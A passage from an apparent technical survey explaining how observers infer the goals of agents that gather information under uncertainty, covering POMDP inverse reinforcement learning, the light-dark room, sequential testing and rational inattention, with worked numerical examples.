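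Rock Sample is the one clear failure. A rover on a four-by-four grid knows where three rocks are but not which are worth sampling. It can check them from a distance with a noisy sensor. Sampling a good rock earns 10, sampling a bad one loses 10, and leaving on the right-hand side earns 1. Under the true reward, the expert's policy is worth 21.11, while the best policy that the solver found for the learned reward is worth only about 7.7. Yet the two policies are equally good under the learned reward, because the constraints ensured that the expert's policy was optimal but didn't prevent a much worse policy from being optimal too. Choi and Kim suspect that their preference for wide margins and sparse rewards led to an unsuitable choice from the many rewards that fit.

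### The trip to the priest

Heaven/Hell is a T-shaped maze with a side corridor. The agent starts at the foot of the T, four moves from the end of either arm. One end is heaven, which gives a reward of +1, and the other is hell, which gives −1. The agent always knows its position but not which end is heaven. A priest at the end of the side corridor, three moves from the start, can tell it. After the agent reaches heaven or hell, it returns to the start and has to find out again.

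In *Solving Large POMDPs using Real Time Dynamic Programming*, Geffner and Bonet used an earlier version of the problem that has a map instead of a priest, which they credit to Sebastian Thrun. Their planner started with estimates computed as if the agent could see everything. At first these estimates sent the agent towards the two possible goals. The agent backed away when it got close enough for the risk to matter, and found the map only by wandering. After a few trials, the planner learned to go to the map first.

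The expert in Choi and Kim's version visits the priest, walks back and goes to heaven. The journey takes ten moves, and an eleventh step returns the expert to the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy has a value of 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹¹) = 8.64. The true reward explains every step, including the visit to the priest, which the expert makes to avoid hell.

The observer had the correct POMDP, so the true reward could have explained the expert's behavior, but the linear program returned a different one. The learned reward gives +1 for moving in particular directions along the expert's route. Choi and Kim write that it "exactly describes the behavior of the expert", who goes first to the priest and then to heaven. It thus rewards parts of a trip for information as if they were valuable in themselves. It is a complete success by their score, since its best policy also has a value of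 8.64.

The objective helps explain the choice. If only heaven gives a reward, an agent that wastes two moves arrives two steps late, which lowers its value at the start by less than 0.2. If each correct move gives +1, a wrong move can lose a whole point immediately. Rewards spread along the route therefore tend to give wider margins. The preference for sparse rewards does little to counteract this, because the true reward is not especially sparse in this format. It has 16 nonzero entries, one for each of the four actions in each of the four states where the agent is in heaven or hell.

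### What an informed agent would do

One way to test whether a learned reward treats gathering information as a goal in itself is to give that reward to an agent that is already fully informed. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) defines informative actions as those that lead to observations but that a fully informed agent would never choose. Walking to the priest is such an action under the true reward. If the learned reward gives an informed agent just as much reason to go, it has failed to capture why the expert went.

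Choi and Kim did not run this test, so what follows is an inference from their results. Suppose a sign at the start shows where heaven is. Under the true reward, the agent should go straight there, which is worth 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁵) = 19.60.

Under the learned reward, the answer depends on which moves are rewarded, since the expert walks the side corridor in both directions. Suppose every step of the expert's journey gives a reward of +1, out and back, including the step that returns it to the start. The values for an informed agent are then as follows.

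| What the informed agent does | Value under the true reward | Value if every step of the journey pays +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to heaven | 19.60 | 100 |
| Visits the priest, then goes to heaven | 8.64 | 100 |
| Walks up and down the side corridor forever | 0 | 100 |

An agent with this reward would have no reason to prefer heaven to the corridor. A planner might still pick the direct route, but only by chance, and Rock Sample shows that such a planner can also choose wrongly. The reward would carry over correctly to the world with the sign if the corridor moves were rewarded only on the way back from the priest. The informed agent would then earn +1 at every step by going straight to heaven, whereas a detour would begin with three unrewarded moves.

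No reward that makes the expert's policy optimal can make the detour strictly better for an informed agent, because the expert passes through the starting square twice. It first turns into the side corridor because it does not know where heaven is. After learning this from the priest, it returns to the square and walks on towards heaven. The learned reward depends on the state and the move but not on the agent's belief, so a large bonus for visiting the priest would send the agent back for another visit. The demonstration therefore contains a small version of the test with the sign. A reward that makes both choices equally good can still pass it, because both are then optimal.

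The observer would get stronger evidence by watching the expert in the world with the sign. If the expert went straight to heaven, the observer could rule out a reward that makes the priest worth a detour. If the expert still visited the priest, it would have to value something about the visit besides learning where heaven is.

Research on fully observed agents supports the idea of watching an agent under more than one set of conditions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities may have the wrong optimal policies under another. Earlier work found that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets can resolve this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues,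 2026) builds on that finding with an algorithm that chooses where to watch the expert next by estimating which environment would be most informative about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. The algorithm learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. The paper's theory does not cover hidden states, but adding the sign is similar to changing the transition probabilities, because a POMDP agent plans over its beliefs and the sign changes how those beliefs develop while leaving the maze as it was.

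### Limiting what the agent could want

An observer can also avoid the error by considering fewer rewards. Choi and Kim did this in their second group of experiments, where the observer has records of the expert's behaviour instead of its controller. The records contain the expert's observations as well as its actions, so the observer can reconstruct the expert's beliefs with Bayes' rule. Access to the expert's observations is a generous assumption, which BToM does not make.

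The reward is now a weighted sum of features, such as "the agent is in heaven". The algorithms start with a guess at the weights, solve the POMDP for the best policy, compare that policy with the records, and adjust the weights to favour the recorded behaviour over every policy found so far. One algorithm compares the values of the policies. The other two compare the total of each feature the agent can expect to experience, with later steps counting for less. Choi and Kim gave the algorithms 2,000 recorded runs of each problem and, for Heaven/Hell, three sets of features.

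| Features in Heaven/Hell | Value reached by comparing feature totals | Time (seconds) | Value reached by comparing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: each heaven, each hell, and everything else | 8.64 | 9–12 | 8.49 |
| 20: one for each state | 8.64 | 333–938 | 5.70 |
| 80: one for each action in each state | 8.64 | 728–826 | 8.47 |

The two algorithms that compare feature totals match the expert's 8.64 with every feature set, so we can't tell from their scores what the agent is being rewarded for, but the features limit the possibilities. With 80 features, the agent could still be rewarded for each step of the route, and with 20 it could still be rewarded for standing beside the priest. With five, the priest's square must have the same reward as every other ordinary square, so the agent can only have reason to visit it for the information it gains there.

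The five-feature rewards should therefore pass the test with the sign. The best policy goes to heaven only if heaven has a higher reward than an ordinary square. An informed agent then does best by reaching heaven as often as it can, and visiting the priest would only delay it. Choi and Kim did not test this either, but it follows from how they defined the features.

Fewer features also helped in Rock Sample. With a separate feature for each of 1,024 combinations of state and action, the three algorithms produced policies with values of −26.42, 17.83 and 19.05. With about a dozen relevant features, they reached 20.84, 20.05 and 20.38, close to the expert's 21.11. Each run still took more than two hours, and across all the problems the algorithms spent an average of 79% of their time solving POMDPs for candidate rewards.

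The restriction works because Choi and Kim built the features from the true reward, in which the priest has no value in himself. BToM's short list of desires protected it in the same way. An observer who does not know the true reward needs another justification for such a restriction, which can hide a real preference. If an agent kept going back to the priest because it enjoyed his company, the observer could not represent that reason with the five features.

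## The light-dark room: uncertain, or fond of the light?

Choi and Kim's five features ruled out a liking for the priest before the observer had seen anything. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, leave open whether their agent is uncertain or likes the light, and try to decide from its movements. The agent has to reach a target in a dark part of a room but sees its own position clearly only near a light, so it first walks away from the target, toward the light. An agent that simply liked the light might take the same path.

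*Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, 2010) introduced the room to robotics as a test for planners that work with beliefs. The robot's goal is at the origin, and the light is strongest where the horizontal coordinate is 5. In one run, the robot believes it is at (2, 2) when it is at (2.5, 0). It moves right, into the light, corrects its estimate of its position on the way, and then goes almost straight to the goal.

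### One path, two reasons

In Straub and colleagues' version, the agent at position x receives the observation

y = x + σ × |h − 5| × w

where h is the horizontal coordinate of x, and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. At the light the agent sees its position exactly. The noise grows in proportion to the distance from the light, and σ sets how fast. If σ is 0.2, an agent at the origin gets readings with a standard deviation of 1.

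Control theorists usually write an agent's aims as costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. This agent minimises the expected value of

J = |x_T − p|² + Σ over t of [ ½ × |u_t|² + c × (h_t − 5)² ]

Here p is the target, x_T is where the agent ends up after 50 time steps, and u_t is its movement command at step t. The agent is penalized for missing the target and for effort. If c is greater than 0, it is also penalized for every step it spends away from the light, whether or not it needs to see. Straub and colleagues added this last term to represent a liking for the light.

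Platt and colleagues' robot is penalized heavily for any uncertainty that remains at the end, so certainty is partly a goal in itself, much as it is for an agent with an information bonus. Straub and colleagues also left out this penalty, so uncertainty hurts their agent only because an agent that misjudges its position will probably miss the target.

In a simplified case, the two motives can produce the same average path. Suppose an agent moves along a line, looks once at a distance d from the light, and then relies on that look alone to walk to the target. Its average squared miss is σ² × d². Another agent has perfect sight but likes the light, and incurs a one-time penalty of c × d² at the point where it turns back. If σ is 0.2 and c is 0.04, both agents face the same trade-off between effort and distance from the light, so they turn back at the same point. But if they turn at d = 2, the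 agent with poor sight will finish with a standard deviation of 0.4 around the target, while the other will hit it every time, apart from any noise in its movements. An observer therefore needs to know how much the paths vary, as well as their average, to have a chance of telling the agents apart.

### Following a belief that nobody can see

Choi and Kim's observer had either the agent's policy or a record of its observations, whereas Straub and colleagues' observer has only the agent's positions. This suits research on human movement, where the commands are signals in nerves and muscles that an experimenter cannot easily record. The observer is given the form of the equations above and has to estimate the unknown numbers in them, such as σ, c and p. Control theorists call this inverse optimal control.

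The method searches for the values of the unknowns that make the observed path most probable. The probability of a path is a product with one factor for each step:

P(path) = P(x_1) × Π over t of P(x_t+1 | x_1, …, x_t)

Each factor depends on the whole path so far, because every earlier position is evidence about what the agent now believes. This would make the calculation unmanageable, but the agent's position and belief together depend only on their values one step earlier. The observer can therefore keep a probability distribution over the agent's belief and update it at each step.

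At each step the observer jointly predicts the agent's next position and belief. The predicted probability of the position the agent then reaches is the factor for that step. The observer also uses this position to revise its distribution over the agent's belief. For example, if an agent heading left towards its target takes a longer step than expected, it probably thinks it is further right than it is.

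For curved dynamics and noise that varies from place to place, even these steps have no exact solution. Straub and colleagues use local linearisation, one of several approximations available for such problems. Near the observed path, they replace each curved function with a straight line that touches it. They represent the agent's belief by its mean and assume that the agent updates it with an extended Kalman filter:

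new estimate = predicted position + K × (observation − expected observation)

The gain K is the weight the agent gives to a surprising observation. The agent's command is a linear function of its estimate. Under these assumptions, every distribution the observer needs is Gaussian, and each step takes only matrix arithmetic. The predicted spread has four sources: the observer's uncertainty about the agent's belief, noise in the agent's movements, noise in its senses, and randomness in its choices, which replaces softmax choice.

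The observed path also makes the forward problem easier. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier inverse methods for biological movement solved the full control problem again for every guess at the unknowns. A typical solver starts with an arbitrary path, finds the best control rule near it, follows that rule to get a better path, and repeats. Straub and colleagues already have the agent's path, so for each guess they work backwards along it once to find the control rule, and forwards once to compute the filter and the likelihood. They don't know the agent's commands, so they linearise around the commands that would best reproduce the path without noise. A complete estimate took 31 to 140 seconds on average on one processor core, depending on the task.

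### Tests on simulated agents

Straub and colleagues first checked the method on four tasks that don't involve liking a place. The unknowns were the cost of effort, the cost of arriving at speed, and the noise levels in the agent's movements and senses. For each task, they simulated agents with 100 different settings of the unknowns and gave the observer 50 trajectories per setting.

The method was compared with a baseline built on maximum causal entropy, a standard form of IRL that assumes the agent sees the true state and treats variation in its behaviour as random choice. The errors in the table are relative to the true value, so 0.11 means an estimate was off by 11%.

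| Task | What the agent does | Median error, full method | Median error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Moves a two-jointed arm to a target | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | Walks to a target with noisy readings of its distance and direction | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | Swings a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart pole | Moves a cart sideways while balancing a pole on it | 0.41 | 3.82 |

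The baseline estimated the noise especially badly, as expected, because it does not model sensory noise. On the reaching task, its noise estimates were poor even when Straub and colleagues supplied the true commands. The table shows that the linear approximations are good enough to recover the unknowns, but these tasks do not test whether an observer can distinguish information-seeking from a preference.

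The experiment used 100 simulated trajectories of an agent in the light-dark room with σ = 0.2 and no liking for the light (c = 0). The agent went to the light and then to the target. Both methods located the target. The full method gave values close to the true σ and c, and so attributed the detour to poor sight. The baseline gave the wrong σ and attributed the detour to a desire to be in the right-hand part of the room.

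As with the sign in Heaven/Hell, the mistake would matter once the agent no longer needed information. If the agent always knew its exact position, an observer who had used the baseline would still expect it to take the detour.

This demonstration used a single setting of the unknowns. The paper's appendix reports a wider test with 100 settings and 50 trajectories for each, and the results are less clear-cut. The full method estimated σ fairly accurately, while the baseline failed completely. But the two methods did about equally well on c, and the baseline was better at locating the target. If the baseline generally mistook uncertainty for a liking for the light, its estimates of c should have been clearly worse than the full method's.

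The range of agents may explain this. In the wider test c lay between 0.01 and 1, so every agent had some liking for the light, and under the cost function as written even 0.01 is strong. An agent that waited beside a target at the origin would incur a penalty of 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 at each step, or about 12 over the whole walk. For comparison, an agent with σ = 0.2 that relied on a single look from the same spot would have an average squared miss of about 2. So even the weakest liking in the wider test could give an agent a stronger reason to approach the light than uncertainty gave the agent in the demonstration. An observer can estimate a liking that strong reasonably well without considering the agent's eyesight.

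The wider test therefore provides little evidence about agents with no preference for the light, which are the ones an observer is most likely to misread. It provides better evidence about the opposite mistake, which is to infer poor sight in agents that go to the light because they like it. Some agents in the test liked the light and could see almost perfectly, and the fairly accurate estimates of σ suggest that the full method usually did not make this mistake about them.

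### Does this agent seek information?

An anonymous reviewer, thanked in the acknowledgements, suggested that the method could not infer information-seeking behaviour. The suggestion was reasonable, because many planners of this general type never seek information. In the textbook case, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and noise of constant size, the best policy is to estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were true. *PODDP* (2019) notes that algorithms that separate estimation from control in this way cannot plan exploratory actions, because they do not model how observations will change the agent's belief.

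Straub and colleagues' simulated agent uses a planner from Li and Todorov (2007), in *Iterative linearization methods for approximately optimal control and estimation*. Its control rule is

u = l + L × (estimated deviation from the planned path)

The planner works out l, L and the filter gains K before the walk begins. The rule responds to the agent's best estimate of its position but not to how sure the agent is. Someone who looked only at this rule might conclude that the agent cannot be looking for information.

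The pull of the light comes from the way the planner computes expected costs. When noise depends on position, estimation and control no longer separate. Applied to this room in one dimension, Li and Todorov's equations imply that an observation at distance d from the light adds

½ × S × K² × σ² × d²

to the expected future cost. S measures how much an error in the agent's estimate would cost it later. For fixed S and K, this is proportional to d², just like the term for liking the light. Li and Todorov themselves remark that such noise acts much like an energy cost.

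Yet the term behaves as the value of information should. It disappears if K is 0, because the agent then ignores what it sees, and at the last observation of the walk, where S is 0 because no later action can depend on the estimate. A liking for the light would remain in both cases. S and K also change during the walk while c stays constant, which gives the observer another clue besides the spread of the paths.

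As a check, Straub and colleagues simulated a second agent that planned as if it could see perfectly but still had to estimate its position from noisy observations. With c = 0, it did not go to the light, and it ended up less certain of its position, with endpoints more scattered around the target. It made the detour only when they gave it a liking for the light. The first agent therefore made the detour because its planner allowed for noisy sight. Adding a liking for the light to the first agent, however, hardly changed its path. This suggests that when an agent already has good reason to visit the light, its average path reveals little about c.

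The agent decides whether to seek information only when it plans. If someone told it its exact position after a few steps, it would no longer need the light, but it would still go there unless it made a new plan, because the trip is already built into l and L. A Tiger agent with a full POMDP policy would stop listening as soon as it was sure enough. The difference matters little in the simulations, where the agent's uncertainty depends mainly on where it walks and the planner can work it out in advance. It would matter more for a person who unexpectedly saw a landmark, because an observer using this model would still expect them to go to the light.

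### Planning with the uncertainty included

Straub and colleagues call their method a first step towards distinguishing epistemic from pragmatic actions. They suggest using a planner whose policy takes the agent's uncertainty into account, such as the one in van den Berg, Patil and Alterovitz (2012), *Motion Planning under Uncertainty using Iterative Local Optimization in Belief Space*. This planner's control rule depends on both the mean and the spread of the belief, so the robot can act differently depending on how sure it is. In the light-dark room, the planner started with a straight line to the goal, which had an expected cost of 49.7. In under a tenth of a second it found a route through the light with an expected cost of 9.61, and the average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 9.46. Van den Berg and colleagues note that Li and Todorov's planner is faster for large problems, but finds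 the best controller only under the assumption that the filter gains are fixed.

The extra information means that planning, and therefore inverse planning, takes more computation. A belief about n quantities includes how each varies with every other, and the running time of each round of planning grows as n⁶, so doubling n multiplies it by about 64. Van den Berg and colleagues also penalise uncertainty at every step, even if it never affects the robot's success. An observer who kept that penalty would also have to consider that the agent might visit the light simply because it dislikes being unsure.

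Both planners describe beliefs as Gaussian, with a single peak, so neither suits an agent choosing between separate possibilities. In Heaven/Hell, a Gaussian belief about where heaven is would be centred midway between the two possible places, where heaven cannot be. Straub and colleagues expect their method to be inaccurate for such beliefs and suggest representing them with many sample points instead. They also doubt that it would work well with many unknowns, because the search could stop at a poor solution and several combinations of values might explain the same behaviour.

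Later research on belief-space planning has mainly addressed the forward problem. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) studies controllers whose actions affect both the state of the world and the quality of later information, which control theorists call the dual effect. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) designs controllers that respond to the current belief while meeting safety requirements. Nobody appears to have published the combination Straub and colleagues proposed, in which an observer infers σ and c by inverting a belief-space planner.

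There is also little evidence from real agents. All the agents in the 2023 tests were simulated, and in the light-dark room they planned the way the full method assumes, which gave it an advantage over the baseline. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Schultheis, 2025) presents this method and a related one for linear systems, and reports tests of the two on simulated tasks and animal reaching data. An animal reaching for a visible target has little reason to make a detour for information. Testing the light-dark result would require people or animals that sometimes have to move away from a goal to see, and a condition in which they can learn their position without going to the light.

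## Paying for evidence: inferring goals from when an agent stops looking

The agent in the light-dark room planned its detour in advance and never reconsidered it. A doctor who orders tests, by contrast, decides after each result whether to order another, and the same choice arises after each measurement when radar is used to detect an aircraft. Decision theorists call these stopping problems. The state of the world stays fixed, each observation carries a penalty, and when the agent stops, it takes a final action whose loss depends on the true state. Looking changes only the agent's belief, so an observer already knows which actions are epistemic and has to infer why the agent looked as much as it did. The agent may have had a lot at stake, faced a small penalty for looking, started out unsure, or enjoyed looking.

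### The last test bought and the first one declined

In an invented example, a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. A test gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the doctor can repeat it at a cost of c each time. She then treats the patient or sends them home, and either mistake results in a loss of L. Each positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 4, and each negative one divides them by 4. Only the lead matters, meaning how many more results there are of one kind than the other.

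| Lead at which the doctor stops | Chance of a mistake | Average number of tests | Expected cost if L = 20, c = 1 | Expected cost if L = 40, c = 2 | Expected cost if L = 20, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 2.94 | 4.12 | 8.24 | 7.06 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 4.85 | 5.15 | 10.31 | 10.00 |

With L = 20 and c = 1, the doctor does best to stop at a lead of two. Doubling both L and c doubles every total and leaves the best choice unchanged, whereas doubling only c makes her stop at a lead of one. An observer can therefore learn the ratio of L to c but not their size. If she chooses by softmax, doubling both L and c would make her choices more consistent, but doubling β would have the same effect, so the observer could not tell the two changes apart.

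A doctor who stops at a lead of two ordered a test when her lead was one and declined another when it was two. Ordering the first implies that L is more than 13.75c, and declining the second implies that it is less than 43.9c. Both bounds account for the option of further tests. Like the first listen in the Tiger problem, the next test at a lead of one has no value by itself, because neither result would give her reason to change her decision.

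The limits also depend on her beliefs. If she thinks the test is right 90% of the time, stopping at a lead of two puts L between 16.4c and 120c. Her starting belief matters too. Being 80% sure the patient is ill before any test is equivalent to one positive result, so a doctor who treats after a single positive may have begun at even odds and needed a lead of one, or begun 80% sure and needed a lead of two.

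A doctor who enjoys testing can look like one with more at stake. Suppose the test has a price of 1, but a second doctor's interest in testing offsets half of that. If a mistake costs her 10, her ratio of stakes to net cost is 20, so she behaves exactly like the first doctor, for whom a mistake costs 20. Raising the price can distinguish them. At a price of 1.25, the second doctor's ratio falls to 13.3 and she stops at a lead of one, while the first doctor's falls only to 16 and she still waits for a lead of two.

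### Testing for a hidden cost of information

In this example the observer sees every test and knows how reliable it is. Economists who study rational inattention usually see only people's final actions. They assume that people choose how much to learn by weighing the benefit against the cost or effort. Caplin and Dean's 2015 paper, *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, shows when people's actions are consistent with this assumption for some cost of information. The observer in their model knows how often the agent takes each action in each true state, across several decision problems, but not what the agent saw.

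Suppose a doctor works in two wards, and half the patients in each are ill. Calling an ill patient healthy or a healthy patient ill carries a loss of 10 in the first ward and 40 in the second. Follow-up shows that she was right about 70% of patients in the first ward and 90% in the second, with the same accuracy for ill and healthy patients.

Caplin and Dean's first condition, "no improving action switches", is that an agent never takes one action when another would have been better given what the agent evidently knew. In the first ward, 70% of the patients the doctor treats are ill, so sending them all home instead would make things worse, and she meets the condition. She would violate it if treating a healthy patient were three times as bad as missing an illness, because treating this group would then have an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 per patient, against 0.7 for sending them home.

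Their second condition, "no improving attention cycles", applies across decision problems. An agent meets it if exchanging information between problems would not raise the total benefit. With one patient from each ward, the doctor's expected loss from mistakes is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 7. If she had been right 90% of the time in the first ward and only 70% in the second, it would be 13. Exchanging the two levels of care would then reduce the loss by 6 without raising the total cost of information, so no cost of information could make that pattern optimal.

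The theorem is that, for a given prior and utility function, some cost of information explains the data exactly when both conditions hold. An optimal agent must meet the second condition because, in each problem, its benefit minus its information cost must be at least as large as it would be with the information the agent used in any other problem. When the observer adds these inequalities around a cycle of problems, every information cost appears once on each side and cancels.

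The converse is harder to show because the observer has to construct a cost that nobody has seen. Caplin and Dean treat the types of information as goods to distribute among the decision problems. If no exchange would increase the total benefit, a classical result on assignment problems gives each good a price at which every problem already has the good with the greatest benefit minus price. Those prices serve as the information costs. In the two wards, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% must cost at least 2, because the doctor declined to do it in the first ward, and at most 8, because she did it in the second.

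The observer does not have to assume a formula for the cost of information, such as a fixed amount per bit. Caplin and Dean also prove that three natural assumptions add no further restrictions on the data: paying no attention costs nothing, more informative evidence never costs less, and an agent can mix two ways of learning for no more than their average cost.

They give an example in which information has no value. An agent can take a safe action worth 7.5 or either of two risky actions. There are two equally likely states, and each risky action is worth 10 in a different one and 0 in the other. The agent takes only risky actions and picks the right one three times in four, so it earns 7.5 on average, the same as if it had learned nothing and taken the safe action. Under the three assumptions, its information must have cost nothing. An observer who allowed negative costs could also conclude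 that the agent enjoys being informed, and could not tell from these data which explanation is right.

The theorem takes the utility function as given. An observer who can choose any utility function can explain any behavior, because an agent that values all outcomes equally satisfies both conditions whatever it does. Ordinary IRL has the same problem, since a reward of zero fits every policy. To infer goals, the observer needs to restrict the utility function or know something about how much the agent looked.

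### From single choices to sequences

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) applies these conditions to agents that gather evidence step by step. The agent acts in at least two environments, with the same sensor and the same cost of looking but different costs for its final actions. In the most general version, the observer knows the agent's prior and how often the agent takes each final action in each true state, but not what the agent observed, how reliable its sensor is, or when it stopped looking.

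The extension works because only the agent's final belief affects its final action. However many readings the agent took, the observer can treat them as a single observation that would have led to the same belief. A strategy for when to stop then becomes a choice of how much information to acquire, as in Caplin and Dean's theorem.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call an agent optimal if, in each environment, its strategy costs no more than any of the strategies it used in the others. This is a weaker standard than true optimality. In the first example, with c = 1, a doctor could stop at a lead of one when a mistake costs 10 and at a lead of two when it costs 60. A lead of three would lower her expected cost in the second case from 6.47 to 5.77, but she would still pass because the observer compares her choices only with strategies she used.

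In sequential hypothesis testing, the agent decides between two or more hypotheses and every observation costs the same. The observer can set that cost to 1, since only ratios matter. If it also knows the average number of observations in each environment, it can compare the full costs directly. For every pair of environments it requires

expected cost of mistakes + average number of observations

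to be no greater under the agent's own strategy than under the strategy from the other environment, with the costs of mistakes held fixed. These conditions are linear in the unknown costs, so standard software can find the costs that satisfy them.

Suppose the doctor stops at a lead of one in a first clinic and two in a second. From her error rates and average numbers of tests, the observer learns that in the first clinic

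0.2 × L + 1 ≤ 0.059 × L + 2.94

so L is at most 13.75 there, and in the second clinic it must be at least 13.75. This is the same threshold as before, but the observer no longer needs to know that the test is right 80% of the time. A third clinic, where she waits for a lead of three, would supply the upper limit of 43.9 for the second. Knowing how long she tested also rules out the explanation that she does not care about mistakes, because a doctor with nothing at stake would not pay for extra tests in one clinic.

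Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested the method on simulated agents. With three environments and 100,000 trials, the true costs of mistakes lay within the set the method returned. Given enough data, the theorem guarantees this for an optimal agent, so the harder question is how large the set is. They plotted it for one environment at a time, with the other costs fixed at their true values. This makes the set look smaller than it is for an observer who must infer all the costs together.

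A larger simulation had 100 environments, four hypotheses and ten million trials. They picked a single estimate from the set by favouring wide margins and small costs, much as Choi and Kim did. Its relative error was 0.042 across 1,200 unknown costs. The true costs were random numbers between 4 and 10, and guessing 7 for all of them would have given an error of about 0.24, so the method clearly extracted information from the behaviour. But 0.042 is the lowest error over a range of settings for the preference for small costs, and an observer would need to know the true costs to choose the setting that way.

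They also consider search, where the agent looks in one place after another for a target that does not move. Looking in the right place reveals the target only with some probability. The best rule is to look next wherever

belief that the target is there × chance of finding it if it is there / cost of looking there

is highest. If one room has a 60% chance of containing the target but costs 3 to search, and another has a 40% chance and costs 1, an agent with equally good sight in both will start with the second. An observer who ignored the costs would wrongly conclude that the agent thought the target was more likely to be there. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's observer needs to know the prior and how often, on average, the agent searches each place for each true location of the target. It does not need to know the order of the searches. In a simulation with three locations, three environments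 and a million trials, the true search costs again lay within the returned set.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, adds quickest detection as a third application, in which an agent monitors noisy readings and has to raise the alarm soon after something changes. Waiting for more readings lowers the risk of a false alarm but delays a true one, so the timing of the alarm reflects how the agent weighs false alarms against delay. Krishnamurthy is more broadly interested in an observer who flies a drone past an adversary's radar and infers the radar's goals from its responses. The observer can create new conditions by changing how the drone moves. Krishnamurthy also discusses how a radar could hide its goals from such an observer.

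### Fitting a model of the doctor

Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, start from an explicit model of diagnosis under time pressure. A doctor chooses which test to run next, when to stop and what to diagnose. A deadline, such as a complication, may arrive first, and its probability depends on both the disease and the test, since some tests are themselves risky. For a patient with disease θ, the doctor's loss is the sum of

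- a(θ), if the diagnosis is wrong
- b(θ), if the deadline arrives before a diagnosis
- w(λ) × price(λ), for each test λ that the doctor orders

The observer wants to infer the weights a, b and w. These can differ between diseases and between tests, so the model can represent a doctor who is especially anxious not to miss one disease or who favours one test for reasons unrelated to its price.

The modelled doctor updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, learning from both test results and the patient's survival. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, but only one can cause a complication during a test, with a 20% chance. If no complication occurs, the probability of that disease falls from 0.50 to 0.44 before she reads the result. She chooses tests by weighing how much their results would lower her expected future loss against their price and the risk of reaching the deadline.

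The observer has a record of every test, result and diagnosis, and must also know the accuracy of each test, the deadline risks, the prices and the doctor's prior. It does not need to know which disease the patient had. It assumes the doctor makes softmax choices and computes how probable the record would be for a given set of weights. It takes a random walk over a grid of weights, solving the doctor's whole decision problem at each new point, and is more likely to move to weights that explain the record well. The weights it visits approximate a probability distribution over what the doctor cares about. The observer can also search for the single most probable set of weights.

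Jarrett and van der Schaar's experiments used only simulated doctors. In one experiment, a doctor checked for conditions that could complicate surgery, and her accuracy weights for the two possible answers were 0.25 and 0.75. From 300 episodes, the method inferred a distribution that peaked at the true weights. In another, one hospital secretly favoured one of two diagnostic tests for the same disease. The method detected the bias from 300 of that hospital's episodes and found no bias in 1,000 episodes from other hospitals. The simulated doctors followed the same model that the method used to interpret them, so the experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions hold.

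In the last test, the simulated doctor looked only one step ahead and demanded more certainty for one diagnosis than for the other, but the observer interpreted her as an optimal planner. The method translated her uneven thresholds into uneven weights on the accuracy of each diagnosis. Jarrett and van der Schaar use these weights to describe what her behaviour prioritises in effect, whatever reasoning produced it, and do not present them as her real motives.

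Such a description can mislead an observer about the stakes. In the earlier example, a doctor who looks one step ahead will always stop at a lead of one, because the next test has no value by itself. An observer who assumes that she plans optimally will conclude that a mistake costs her less than 13.75c, even if it costs 100c. If the laboratory then sells tests only in pairs, the observer will expect her to refuse a pair at a lead of one. She will buy it, because it lowers her chance of a mistake from 0.20 to 0.104, which is worth 9.6c to her, and the pair costs only 2c.

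In Jarrett and van der Schaar's framework, the observer can reduce this risk by comparing several kinds of planner, including one that looks a single step ahead and one that only tries to reduce its uncertainty. In principle, this could distinguish a doctor who orders tests to choose better treatments from one who orders them only to become more certain, but none of their simulations includes a doctor of the second kind.

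### What each observer needs

| | Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy | Jarrett and van der Schaar |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | The true state and the final action; for hypothesis testing, also the average number of observations | Every test, its result and the final diagnosis |
| What it must know already | The agent's prior | The agent's prior, test accuracies, deadline risks and prices |
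| Number of environments | At least two | One can be enough |
| How it treats imperfect choices | As violations of the conditions, apart from sampling error | As softmax choice |
| Main computation | Finding costs that satisfy a set of inequalities | Solving the agent's problem for each candidate |
| Result | Every set of costs that fits | A distribution over weights, and the most probable set |

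With the inequalities, the observer does not have to solve the forward problem, because the agent has already found its good strategies and the observer only has to compare them with one another. But the observer learns little about strategies the agent has not used. Caplin and Dean's basic construction assigns an infinite cost to any information the agent was never seen to use. Jarrett and van der Schaar's observer can predict what the doctor would do with a new test or a new price, but its predictions are only as reliable as its assumptions about her beliefs and planning.

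The two methods also need different data. A hospital records tests and results but may never learn for certain what was wrong with a patient, so it cannot use the method that depends on the true state. The drone's operator knows exactly where the drone was but cannot see the radar's measurements, and so cannot use the method that starts from the agent's test results.

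## Shaking a box: how well people recognise that someone is trying to learn

The observers in the last section knew a lot at the start, such as the agent's prior or the accuracy of its tests. People who watch someone search usually know much less, but they often draw conclusions anyway. If a friend looks only in shallow drawers and trays, for example, he has probably lost something small, such as his keys. Psychologists have recently begun to measure how well people make such judgements and to study how they make them.

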